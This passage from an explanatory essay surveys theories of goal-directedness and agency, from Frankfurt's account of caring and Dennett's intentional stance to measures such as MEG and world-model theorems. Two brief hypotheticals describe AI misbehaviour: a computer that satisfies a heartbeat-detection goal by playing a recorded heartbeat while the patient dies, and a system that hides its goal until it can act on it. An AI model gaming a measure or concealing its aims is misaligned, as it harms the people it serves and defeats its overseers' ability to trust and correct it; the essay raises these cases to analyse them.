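The answer makes the theory more plausible but weakens its starting point. The bacterium's norms had force because it could die, but the striker's norms come from a pattern of life that can conflict with staying alive. If a pattern like that is enough, metabolism is one source of norms among several. Barandiaran and colleagues accept this, and say that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk notes that the three conditions do not include being alive, and draws on this when discussing whether groups and combinations of people and machines can be autonomous agents.

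This account also counts unwanted habits as identities. Smoking, for example, sustains itself because each cigarette makes the next more likely. But a smoker trying to quit would not accept that the habit's needs are their own goals.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of caring covers this case without mentioning survival. In *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982) and later essays, he distinguished caring from wanting. A want can last a moment and disappear without the person minding, and a smoker who wants a cigarette would gladly lose the desire. Someone who cares about a thing identifies with it, so that they are worse off when it does badly and better off when it does well, and they guide their conduct by it over time. They also want to go on wanting it, and would act if they noticed their concern fading. The hunger striker wants food but cares about the cause in this way.

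Frankfurt thought that people don't simply choose what to care about. Sometimes they find that they cannot bring themselves to act otherwise, as in the words attributed to Martin Luther, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Frankfurt thought this constraint comes from the person's own will, unlike an addict's craving.

By this standard the mouse probably doesn't care about cheese, because once it is full it doesn't try to get its appetite back. Frankfurt's account also suggests that we could detect caring by observing what someone does when their own values are about to change. However, a planner with a good enough model of itself might pass this test without caring. If offered a pill that would permanently remove its taste for cheese, it could refuse because it predicts that it would then eat less cheese. It would be protecting its evaluator as a means of getting cheese. To meet Frankfurt's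 standard, it would also need an attitude towards its own desire, which a simple planner lacks.

### Can a machine have goals of its own?

Arguments in 2026 about whether machines can have their own goals depend largely on where the machines' standards of success come from. Rafiee and Sutton distinguish whether a system evaluates its own behaviour as it acts from whether the standards it uses come from the system itself. In their view, reinforcement learning makes substantial progress towards the first, because an agent learns from experience whether a course of action was good, but the reward function still comes from outside. Some agents depend less on outside standards because they earn rewards for learning to predict or control more of their surroundings, but Rafiee and Sutton conclude that nobody has yet built a fully autonomous system in the enactive sense.

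López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, treat agency as more than goal-directedness. They distinguish four properties of living systems. A system is autonomous when it regenerates the constraints that make it work, such as membranes and enzymes. It is goal-directed when its activity favours its continued viability. Agency begins when the system changes how it interacts with its environment in anticipation of possible futures, and open-endedness is the ability to change what counts as viable. Goal-directedness in this sense needs no search, which would make it more basic than planning. López-Díaz and Gershenson warn against treating agency as a basic given of life, since that explains nothing, and against attributing it to anything that returns to a preferred state, such as a thermostat. They list the 2009 definition as an example of the second mistake. This seems unfair,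 because that definition already requires the norm to come from the system itself.

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, also require more than autonomy and goal-directedness, but they don't require self-maintenance. They require an agent to act on beliefs and desires, to choose actions that follow rationally from them, and to be explainable in those terms. Their example is a simulated agent in a maze much like the mouse's, with cheese in one arm and a shock in the other. The agent combines beliefs about where it is with built-in preferences about what it will observe. By altering the agent's model, they produce versions with no agency, some agency and a lot, none of which has to eat to stay alive.

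In *Who cares about a computation?*, the mathematician David Spivak (2026) argues that caring goes beyond any particular goal. Suppose someone puts a computer in charge of a patient and defines success as detecting a heartbeat. The computer could meet that definition by installing a device that plays the sound of a heartbeat while the patient dies. A person who cared would see that the measure had failed and rush to the patient. Spivak thinks present-day computers can pursue a goal doggedly through setbacks but don't care. He expects people will eventually build machines that do care. One might look after the servers it runs on. Besides monitoring the servers, it would have to be bothered by damage to them, and repairing the damage would have to be the easiest way to stop the bother.

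Spivak admits to having no theory of care and not knowing how to specify this part. Evolution has not produced a complete solution either. Saccharin satisfies a taste for sugar without supplying energy, even though Spivak describes bodily feelings as hard to fake or override. The difference between an animal and the computer with the heartbeat recording may therefore be one of degree. Animals have many overlapping signals, and animals whose signals misled them too badly left fewer descendants.

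Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim. In *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, they say they have already built an agent with "endogenous goals". It moves around a simple virtual world and has to meet three competing needs to "survive". It works out which need is most pressing, given its other needs and the opportunities around it, and revises its plans as it goes. They contrast it with a large language model, which loses nothing by making something up, whereas their agent comes closer to dying if it is wrong about how to meet a need. They hope that such a system might have feelings, which would raise the separate question of its moral status.

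The agent's needs do more than a single fixed target would, because they change what it attends to and when it acts. But its designers chose those needs and decided what happens when the agent fails to meet them. The computer running the simulation doesn't depend on the agent finding its virtual resources, and the designers can restart the program after each "death". Solms and colleagues cite the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who doubts that computation alone is enough for consciousness. Seth concedes that physical robots with real requirements for energy and structural integrity could have a real, non-biological form of homeostasis, though not autopoiesis. Solms and colleagues respond that other researchers have shown autopoiesis can be engineered too. But Seth's concession is about robots that can run down or break, and this agent has only a simulated body.

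## The goal as an observer's best description

Daniel Dennett held that a system has goals if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as having them, and that nothing further has to be true of it. He would therefore have seen little point in asking whether a simulated agent's goals are really its own. On his view, search, habit and metabolism can all produce behaviour that is predictable in this way, but having a goal doesn't consist in any of them.

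### The intentional stance

Dennett described three ways to predict a system. An observer who takes the physical stance works from the laws of physics and what the system is made of. In the design stance, the observer assumes that the system will work as designed. People can predict this way that an alarm clock set for seven will ring at seven, even if they know nothing about its circuits. In the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants.

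The intentional stance doesn't help explain how a stone falls. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) point out in *Agents and Devices* that anyone who says the stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The go program AlphaGo is at the opposite extreme from the stone. Its move-choosing network plays well even without tree search. A mechanical description of that network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win" is very short.

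Dennett thought that the patterns the intentional stance picks out are objective. He imagined Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. A woman on the phone asks her husband whether he is bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour, and tells him to pick up some wine. A human who overhears her can predict that a car will soon pull up and two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. A Martian has to calculate the paths of an enormous number of particles to predict the same thing, and would find the human's success baffling. A Martian who never noticed beliefs and desires would be missing something real, because they make human behavior easier to predict whether or not anyone uses them to do so.

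But Dennett denied that there is a deeper fact behind the pattern. If two different sets of beliefs and desires predicted someone's behaviour equally well, there need not be any further fact about which set is true.

How well the intentional stance works still depends on the mechanism. Once the mouse has eaten its fill of cheese, an observer who takes the stance predicts that it will turn right. This is correct for the planning mouse but wrong four times in a row for the mouse that relies on stored values. The observer could keep the description by adding that the second mouse still wants cheese, or hasn't realised it is full, but each addition makes the description longer and less useful for predicting anything else.

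### Every policy maximises something

The intentional stance needs some limit on which goals an observer may propose, because without one any behaviour at all will fit. Take any policy π and define a utility function that pays 1 for doing what π does:

U_π(h, a) = 1 if π might choose action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The policy π receives a utility of 1 at every step, and no policy can receive more, so π maximises U_π. For the mouse that always turns left, U_π assigns 1 to each left turn. A stone rolling downhill also maximises a utility function of this kind. Every system therefore maximises some utility function, so we can't predict a system's behaviour from the fact that it does.

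Rohin Shah used this point against a common argument that very capable AI systems would pursue goals. The argument starts from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if they were maximising expected utility. People who break the conditions can lose out by their own standards, for example by paying to swap A for B, B for C, and C for A again. Some writers concluded that very capable AI systems would avoid such losses, and would therefore maximise expected utility and pursue goals. Shah replied that maximising a utility function does not make a system goal-directed, because every behaviour maximises some utility function, including behaviours that are not goal-directed. A robot that only twitches, for instance, maximises a function that rewards each twitch.

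The forum post *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that this argument is technically sound but holds that it leaves out an important connection between consistency and goals. Grace (2021) also disagrees with Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Grace treats coherence arguments as describing a pressure on systems with inconsistent aims, which have a reason, by their own standards, to become more consistent. That may well be right for a system that already has aims, but it doesn't explain how the twitching robot would acquire any.

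Shah claimed only that coherence arguments do not imply danger without further assumptions about the world or about which utility functions to consider. Shah also agreed that describing a system as maximising expected utility is no longer empty once someone specifies everything it would do in other circumstances.

A modest assumption about the mouse's utility function is enough to rule out some behaviour as utility maximisation. Suppose the function depends only on what the mouse finds, with c for cheese, w for water and 0 for nothing. The mouse prefers the left arm if 0.8c is greater than 0.3c + 0.7w, which means that 0.5c is greater than 0.7w. If the experimenter swaps the arms in front of the mouse and it still prefers the left arm, 0.5c must be less than 0.7w. No values meet both conditions, so a mouse that turns left whatever the arms contain maximises no utility function over food and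 drink, unless the two arms are exactly tied.

### Separating the goal from the competence

A mouse that keeps turning left after the swap may not want cheese, or it may want cheese and be bad at getting it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, express this ambiguity by splitting a policy π into a reward function R, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the behaviour if p(R) = π.

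For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that makes the pair fit. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward is. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three extreme pairs that fit every policy:

- A planner that always produces π, with a reward of 0 for everything. The mouse wants nothing and turns left anyway.
- A planner that takes whichever action pays most at once, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does. The mouse wants to turn left, so it does.
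- A planner that takes whichever action pays least, with a reward of −1 for doing what π does. The mouse hates turning left and always does what it hates most.

These explanations predict exactly the same behaviour as the ordinary one, in which the mouse wants cheese and plans well. So does one in which the mouse hates cheese but plans skilfully to get as much of it as possible.

Watching the mouse for longer would not help, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy. Preferring the simplest pair would not rule out the three extreme pairs either. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. For any pair that fits, applying p to R gives the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. A little extra code is enough to turn the policy into any of the three extreme pairs, so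 all three are about as simple as a fitting pair can be.

The pair that people would consider reasonable is probably more complicated, because it has to specify each human bias and its strength. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the extreme pairs are simple if the programming language makes the conversions short. They conjecture that the reasonable pair is complex, and support this with arguments like the one above.

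The ambiguity could make a machine built to serve people by inferring what they want perform badly. If it has no information about how rational they are, every policy it could follow has some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the worst possible.

People can still judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, and call these normative assumptions. The intentional stance relies on the normative assumption that the system is roughly rational.

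The proof concerns only behaviour, so evidence about mechanism could rule out some of the pairs. A recording from the mouse's brain might show that it predicts cheese before it turns, which would count against the hypothesis that it wants nothing. The recording might still not settle whether the mouse loves cheese or hates it, because an engineer can build the same planner to maximise a value or minimise a penalty, and the choice of label is partly a convention.

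### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues make an observer's assumptions explicit and then calculate what follows from them. They compare two kinds of explanation. A device explanation gives a rule that links inputs to outputs. An agent explanation gives a goal and assumes that the system usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it. The observer gives each kind a starting probability of one half and then applies Bayes' rule:

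P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / (P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device))

Each probability on the right is an average over many possible agents or devices. If only one in a trillion device rules fits the behaviour, that rule adds very little to the average. This protects against the triviality problem, because an observer who allows a separate goal for every possible behaviour has to give each goal very little probability.

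As an invented example, suppose a mouse is equally likely to be a device that turns left 95% of the time or an agent that picks the better arm for cheese 95% of the time. Ten left turns in the original maze, where the left arm is better, leave the odds even because both explanations predict them equally well. The experimenter then swaps the arms, and the mouse turns right three times. Each right turn has a probability of 0.95 if the mouse is an agent and 0.05 if it is a device, so the odds in favour of an agent are now 19³, or 6,859 to 1.

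Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. The device explanation allowed the triangle to respond only to its last move and the cell in front of it, which still leaves about 10¹⁴ possible rules. The agent explanation allowed it to aim for any of the balloons. When the triangle went in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device explanation by hundreds of millions to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent explanation by about 900 to one. The method still classified the triangle as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough, because that balloon was so hard to reach.

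In another test, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, then turned away before reaching it and went to the green one. An observer who assumes that agents never change their goals would find the device explanation far more likely, while one who allows occasional changes would strongly favour the agent explanation. Both see the same movements, so the answer depends partly on their starting assumptions. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the result a subjective probability.

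### Adapting when actions have different effects

A definition can also refer to what a system would do if the world were different. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The mouse turns left because of what turning left leads to, and would turn right if the contents of the arms were swapped. A stone would roll down the hill in the same way whatever effect reaching the bottom had.

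Their method starts from a causal model, which shows how variables affect one another. Some variables describe events, such as the direction in which the mouse turns. Others, called mechanism variables, determine how the events depend on each other, such as the rule for what each arm of the maze contains. If changing that rule changes the rule by which the mouse chooses, the mouse is a candidate for being an agent.

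Devaluation experiments on rats are similar, but they change the value of an outcome. In both cases, the timing of the policy change matters, because the mouse with stored values also adapts, but later. A trained network with fixed parameters might never adapt, even though training in a different maze would have produced a different network. In that case, the system that adapts is the network together with its training process.

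Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt both worked on this definition and later criticised it, with other colleagues, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox et al., 2024). They object that nothing determines which variables count as mechanisms. In their example, two essentially equivalent models represent the same mouse, one with mechanism variables and one without, and the 2022 method finds an agent only in the first. They also wanted to measure goal-directedness by degree, which fits Dennett's view better than a yes-or-no answer.

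### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better an observer can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. They call the measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG.

A goal alone doesn't predict anything until the observer assumes some level of competence. For every level that is possible, MEG therefore considers the policy that is as random as it can be while still doing that well. This adds no assumptions beyond the goal and the level of success. MEG then picks whichever of these policies best predicts the actual decisions:

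MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π[Σ (log π′(d | s) − log(1/n))]

Here U is the utility function, π is the system's actual policy, and π′ ranges over the maximally random policies for U. Each decision d is a choice among n options after the system observes s. The sum is over all decisions, and E_π is the average when the system follows π. With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits.

The paper's example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and moves towards it 80% of the time. (This 80% describes the mouse's choices. In the maze with two arms, the 0.8 is the chance of finding cheese on the left.) Cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. The maximally random policies then have the form

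P(towards) = e^β / (e^β + e^(−β))

where β measures how reliably the mouse pursues cheese. The best prediction sets P(towards) to 0.8, which makes β the natural logarithm of 2. The score is

0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 − log₂ 0.5 = −0.72 + 1 = 0.28 bits

A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 1 bit, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that did so 95% of the time would score 0.71 bits, and one that did so 50% of the time would score 0. A mouse that went towards the cheese 20% of the time would score 0.28 bits, the same as one that did so 80% of the time, because avoiding cheese that reliably is just as hard to do by accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who finds this odd can give the mouse that avoids cheese a negative score.

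A mouse that always turned left would score 0 for cheese in this example, since it would find the cheese only half the time. In the maze, where the left arm always has the better odds, the same mouse would score 1 bit. The measure can distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that always turns left only if the situation would lead them to act differently.

MEG avoids the triviality problem by letting the observer exclude the system's own actions from the utility function. If actions are included, every policy without randomness gets the maximum score for doing what it does. Even with actions excluded, the measure can't always distinguish a final goal from a step on the way to it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects the final outcome only through some intermediate state, the system appears at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards the outcome. If opening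 a door affects the mouse's chance of cheese only by getting it into the left arm, the mouse will seem to want to reach the left arm at least as much as it wants cheese. The search view explained why the mouse would lose interest in the door once the cheese was worthless, but an observer using MEG would need data from that changed situation to show this loss of interest.

Easy goals also provide less evidence. In a small grid with a cliff, the best policy scored 37.8 nats when the goal was a single square and 18.9 when it covered four squares (a nat is about 1.44 bits). When MacDermott and colleagues used a neural network to find the utility function that best explained the four-square policy, the score was 35.4. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its behavior better than the four-square goal it was optimal for.

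"Measuring Goal-Directedness" advises reading maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) as a measure of the evidence for goal-directedness. A low score may mean only that the observer chose the wrong variables, and a high score covers only the situations the system meets. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a single different choice at the start leads them to different parts of the world.

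### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Each of these methods requires the observer to make choices before measuring anything. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that such choices are unavoidable. They start from the 2009 conditions (individuality, being the source of one's actions, and acting according to a norm) and add adaptivity as a separate condition. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a reference frame, meaning a set of prior commitments.

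An observer has to decide where the system ends. A person's stick can be part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. The observer also has to choose which causal variables to include, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, as Abel and colleagues note, that their method is relative to this choice. Another decision is which goals are meaningful, because even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so. Finally, the observer has to decide what counts as adaptive, because a policy that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive in one sense but a fixed rule in another.

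Abel and colleagues do not formally compare frames, and they leave a proof for later work. Their examples show that "is this an agent?" is an incomplete question until a frame is specified, but not that every answer is equally good. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but once two people agree on the frame, they can be right or wrong about how fast a train is going. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, yet they also suggest that observers might select frames by how useful the frames are for prediction or explanation. An observer who wants to predict what the mouse will do after the swap would then have a reason to prefer a frame that makes this possible over one that doesn't.

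Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes the fit between a system and the observer's model of it. In one of their examples, a mouse is in a grid without cheese. Nothing it does can bring it closer to cheese, so wandering at random is as good a strategy as any. MEG gives this mouse a score of 0, which seems right for a measure of evidence, but the score doesn't show whether the mouse wants cheese.

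Their objection about the level of detail is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just some food. It may want to eat now, or to keep the cheese from other mice. An experimenter can test any two of these descriptions against each other by finding a situation where they predict different choices, but there will always be more descriptions to test.

A second mouse causes another difficulty. MEG treats the rest of the world as responding to the mouse's actions by fixed rules, but a rival's actions depend on what it expects the first mouse to do. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell. Game theory can represent such cases, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

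Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system would settle the matter. Different mechanisms can pursue the same goal, and a mouse may reliably find cheese while its brain represents only "something yellow". They also cite research on mice that found brain activity that tracked progress through a task without explicitly representing the goal.

To test whether goals can be read from a network's internals, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained probes to tell from a network's raw parameters which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded in the parameters, though they allow that the probes may have been unsuited to the job. But the parameters determine what a network does. If the networks trained on one task classify examples differently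 from those trained on the other, the difference must be in the parameters in some form, even if these probes couldn't detect it. The networks also only sorted data points into classes, so the test has limited bearing on systems that act to bring something about.

They would rather study how goal-directed behaviour arises in realistic simulations of many agents, and they accept that the existing measures can be useful if people state the assumptions behind them. This position is compatible with Dennett's claim that the patterns are real. How well a description fits a system depends on the description as well as the system, but it is still a fact that some descriptions are more useful than others.

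### Behaviour or structure?

Adam Shimi once defended a purely behavioural definition of goal-directedness. Shimi argued that the reason to ask whether an AI system is goal-directed is to predict whether it will be safe and useful, and that both depend only on what it does. Two systems that would behave identically in every possible situation should therefore count as equally goal-directed, even if one is just a giant lookup table. Researchers might still have to examine a system's internal structure, but only to work out how it would behave.

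Richard Ngo objected that people rarely understand mental states this way. Someone can be angry without hitting anyone, or can pretend to be angry, and both cases are hard to capture with a definition based on behaviour alone. Ngo also doubted that Shimi's two systems could exist. An infinite table could match a generally intelligent system in every situation, but any finite system that did so would probably have to think in much the same way. Theorems about what competent behaviour implies about a system's inner structure are relevant to part of this claim.

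Another participant questioned the logic of Shimi's argument. Even if safety depends only on behaviour, goal-directedness could be one of the causes of that behaviour, and a cause can be defined by more than its effects. Shimi conceded most of these criticisms.

Ngo objects more broadly to relying on the intentional stance for AI. The stance works well for mice and people because observers already know roughly what they want, but observers have no such knowledge about a neural network with a trillion parameters. Real agents also have limited abilities, so they may pursue a goal without taking the best action for it. An observer who assumes rationality will misread their mistakes as evidence of different goals, which is the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Ngo argues that researchers have to look at a limited agent's cognition to predict what it will do in a new situation.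 For example, it would be hard to tell from a few games whether AlphaGo was using its tree search or only one of its networks, but knowing which would help to predict its play in unfamiliar positions.

The forum post *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* applies the term to both behaviour and mechanism. It draws an analogy with the theory of computation, where a deterministic machine has only one possible next step and a non-deterministic machine can have several. A deterministic machine that emulates a non-deterministic one is non-deterministic in behaviour but deterministic in mechanism. Similarly, a system could be goal-directed in behaviour without the mechanism that people associate with goals.

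In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi took a softer position. Shimi denied being a behaviourist and agreed that knowing a system's structure is probably the only practical way to check whether it is goal-directed. But a structural definition also has to pick out structures that lead to certain kinds of behaviour, so Shimi thought specifying those kinds would still be progress. A reader asked how this approach would handle a system that pretends to have no goal. Shimi replied that the system would eventually have to act on its goal to achieve it, but was unsure whether anyone could detect the deception before then.

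That reply reasonably defends the definition, because a deceptive system's complete behaviour includes what it does once it stops pretending. But it does little to help someone who has to decide whether to trust the system now. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a paper from 2026, proposes intervening on systems to find out whether they contain mechanisms that store and stabilise information about a goal or only appear to have a goal. For the mouse, this would mean changing whatever in its brain represents the value of cheese and seeing whether it still turns left.

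## What competent behaviour proves about inner structure

In 2019 the AI researcher Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, a question researchers now call the agent structure problem. If it does, anyone who watches a system act competently enough can conclude that it plans, without looking inside. Garrabrant admitted that neither phrase had a clear meaning, and hoped that trying to make the claim true would show what they should mean. He suggested that the architecture might consist of a world model, a goal, and a search for outputs that the model predicts will lead to the goal.

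### The giant lookup table

A giant lookup table seems to be a counterexample to the idea that competent behaviour proves inner structure. The table gives an action for every sequence of observations a system could receive. With the right entries, it would behave exactly like a planner without predicting or comparing anything.

Garrabrant replied that some process has to produce the right entries. Almost all tables of that size would produce nonsense, and perhaps the only way to find a good one is with something that has an agent-like architecture. A program that printed every possible table would not avoid the problem, because someone would still have to pick out the good one. Garrabrant therefore offered a longer version of the conjecture, in which a program that behaves like an agent implies agent-like architecture in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it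 to someone's attention.

This version is more plausible but less useful. The Sphex wasp responds the same way whenever it meets the same stimulus, and Garrabrant wanted a definition broad enough to count evolution as the agent-like process behind this behaviour. By that standard, search during training is enough to satisfy the conjecture. It would then hold for both the mouse that plans and the mouse that relies on stored values, so we couldn't use it to determine which one is at the fork.

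The table also quickly becomes too large to be practical. If a system can observe ten different things at each step, a table covering 20 steps needs 10²⁰ rows for the last step alone. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) argue in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* that realistic agents in complex environments can't work this way. Someone deciding whether to walk or take the bus would need an entry for every combination of weather, bus reliability, timing and goals. Such agents must instead encode general facts, such as that rain makes walking less attractive. This is a good argument against giant tables, but it doesn't rule out habits, which are also compact. For example, "walk unless it is raining" is a short rule that can be followed without making any predictions.

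### Narrowing the question

John Wentworth proposed a sharper version in 2022. He wanted a proof that if a system robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states, it very probably contains a world model and a search process. Proving that the system behaves as if it had them would not be enough. The search process also has to be a distinct part that receives a problem, returns a plan and does not otherwise interact with the rest of the system.

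One reader doubted that good agents must have such tidy parts, and described an algorithm that keeps improving a plan by trying it out on temporary world models, without ever storing a lasting one. The algorithm would eventually reach the same plan as a tidy planner, but would generally need more computation. A proof that good agents must have these parts would therefore probably have to assume that the agents are efficient as well as successful.

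Alex Altair's research group, Dovetail, sketched a possible theorem in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*. The group imagined running every possible policy in a wide range of environments, then discarding those that perform badly and those with very long descriptions, which would remove the giant tables. Researchers could also keep adding environments until any given table ran out of relevant rows. The group hoped to find a formula that would give the minimum amount of agent structure a policy must have, based on its performance, description length and running time.

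If the environments are all mazes without loops, no test of performance will distinguish a wall-following program from a planner. Dovetail had not defined "amount of agent structure" or several other terms precisely enough for its claim to be true or false. *Agent structure problem*, a page on the group's wiki, calls the idea a "pre-formal conjecture".

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible "must be isomorphic with the system being regulated". This appears to settle the part about world models. But according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, people disagree about whether the paper, which more than 1,700 works have cited, shows what its title claims.

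In Conant and Ashby's proof, a regulator sees the state of a system and chooses a response, and the state and response together determine an outcome. The regulator's task is to make the outcome as predictable as possible. If it sometimes produced outcome A and sometimes outcome B in the same state, it could make outcomes more predictable by always producing whichever of the two is more common overall. The best regulator therefore produces only one outcome in each state. It might still use different responses to produce that outcome, but this variation is unnecessary, so the simplest such regulator always responds to a given state in the same way. Conant and Ashby call its rule for turning states into responses a model of the system.

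Almost any fixed rule can be a model in this sense, including one that gives the same response in every state. If the left arm of the maze always contains cheese, a mouse that turns left without looking is a perfect regulator, and "turn left" counts as its model of the maze. A mouse that always chose an empty arm would also be a perfect regulator, because the theorem's standard is whether outcomes are predictable, not whether they are good. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) makes the same general complaint about this theorem and a related one from control theory. Both theorems define "internal model" so loosely that the term covers systems that don't use one.

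In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth proposed a repair in which the regulator receives information in two stages and has to remember what it needs from the first. Suppose the mouse watches the experimenter stock the maze in the morning and chooses in the afternoon. If it always faces the same two arms with the same appetite, it only needs to remember which arm to choose. But suppose it has to choose between the left arm and a guaranteed piece of cheese whose size it learns only in the afternoon. The best choice then depends on how likely the left arm is to contain cheese, so the mouse has to remember that probability.

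Wentworth proves that if the second stage can present enough different choices, an optimal regulator that stores as little as possible must store, in some form, exactly the probabilities that the earlier evidence supports. Those stored probabilities are a model in the ordinary sense. But the proof assumes perfect decisions and the smallest possible memory, and real brains and networks don't decide perfectly or store as little as possible.

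*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. The observer supplies the model, much as in Dennett's intentional stance, and the model may be trivial. The theorem can therefore cover devices that work without any apparent model, but it doesn't establish what is inside them.

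### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result about agents that can pursue many different goals. The agent receives a goal as input and chooses its actions based on that goal. A goal can be a series of subgoals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such series. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a fixed sequence of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest series.

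The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can always see which state it is in, and that it can get from any state to any other. The environment's probabilities must not change, and the agent must not choose at random. The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. δ is therefore the largest fraction by which the agent can fall short of the best policy.

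Let P be the true probability that an action taken in one state leads to another state. Richens and colleagues show how to calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.8, the depth is 101 and the agent does at least half as well as possible, the error is at most 0.08. If the agent does only a tenth as well as possible, the error can be up to 0.18 at the same depth, but is less than 0.02 at depth 10,001. So even an unreliable agent reveals an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals.

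The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose the mouse presses one of two levers and then visits the left arm ten times. If it pressed the first lever, it succeeds by finding cheese on at most k visits, and if it pressed the second, by finding cheese on more than k. The second lever is almost certain to succeed when k is 3 and still has a 68% chance when k is 7, but when k is 8, the first lever is better, with a 62% chance. A mouse that always chooses well therefore switches from the second lever to the first at k = 8, which shows that the chance of cheese is roughly 0.8. More visits give a more precise estimate.

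Richens and colleagues tested a version of this method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about competence. The average error in the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals the agents could handle. The method can therefore work under weaker conditions than the theorem requires, at least in a simple environment.

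Richens and colleagues prove that when an agent looks only one step ahead, even perfect performance on goals that must be met immediately after its first action places no useful limit on any transition probability. If a mouse that wants cheese on its next step goes left, we learn only that cheese is at least as likely there as on the right. The probabilities could be 0.8 and 0.3, or 0.02 and 0.01.

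An agent with a single long-term goal reveals some, but not all, of its environment's structure. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider an observer who initially regards all possible environments with n states and m actions as equally likely. If the observer learns which policy is best for some reward function, they gain exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. With 20 states and five actions, this is about 46 bits, whereas a complete description of the environment would need 1,900 independent probabilities.

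Writing the policy as a table, with one of five actions for each of 20 states, also takes 46 bits. A 20-row lookup table therefore carries as much information about the environment as a planner that behaves the same way. Harwood and colleagues say explicitly that their result does not show what form any internal model takes.

### Agents that are good on average

The 2025 theorem applies to an agent that never chooses at random, can see everything relevant, and reaches a minimum level of performance on every goal in the set. Two papers from 2026 relax these conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows random choices and hidden states, but requires the agent to do more than half as well as possible on every goal. Without that requirement, the mouse could choose a lever by tossing a coin. It would always do at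 least half as well as the best policy, and its choices would reveal nothing about the maze.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires only good average performance. The proof treats each either-or goal as a bet. Suppose one lever succeeds 75% of the time and the other 25%. The better lever is 0.25 above an even chance, and this difference is the bet's margin. Always pressing the worse lever would give the mouse a third of the best possible success rate, so its regret, measured as a proportion of the best rate, would be two thirds. In general, if w is the probability of making the worse bet and m is the margin, the regret is

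δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

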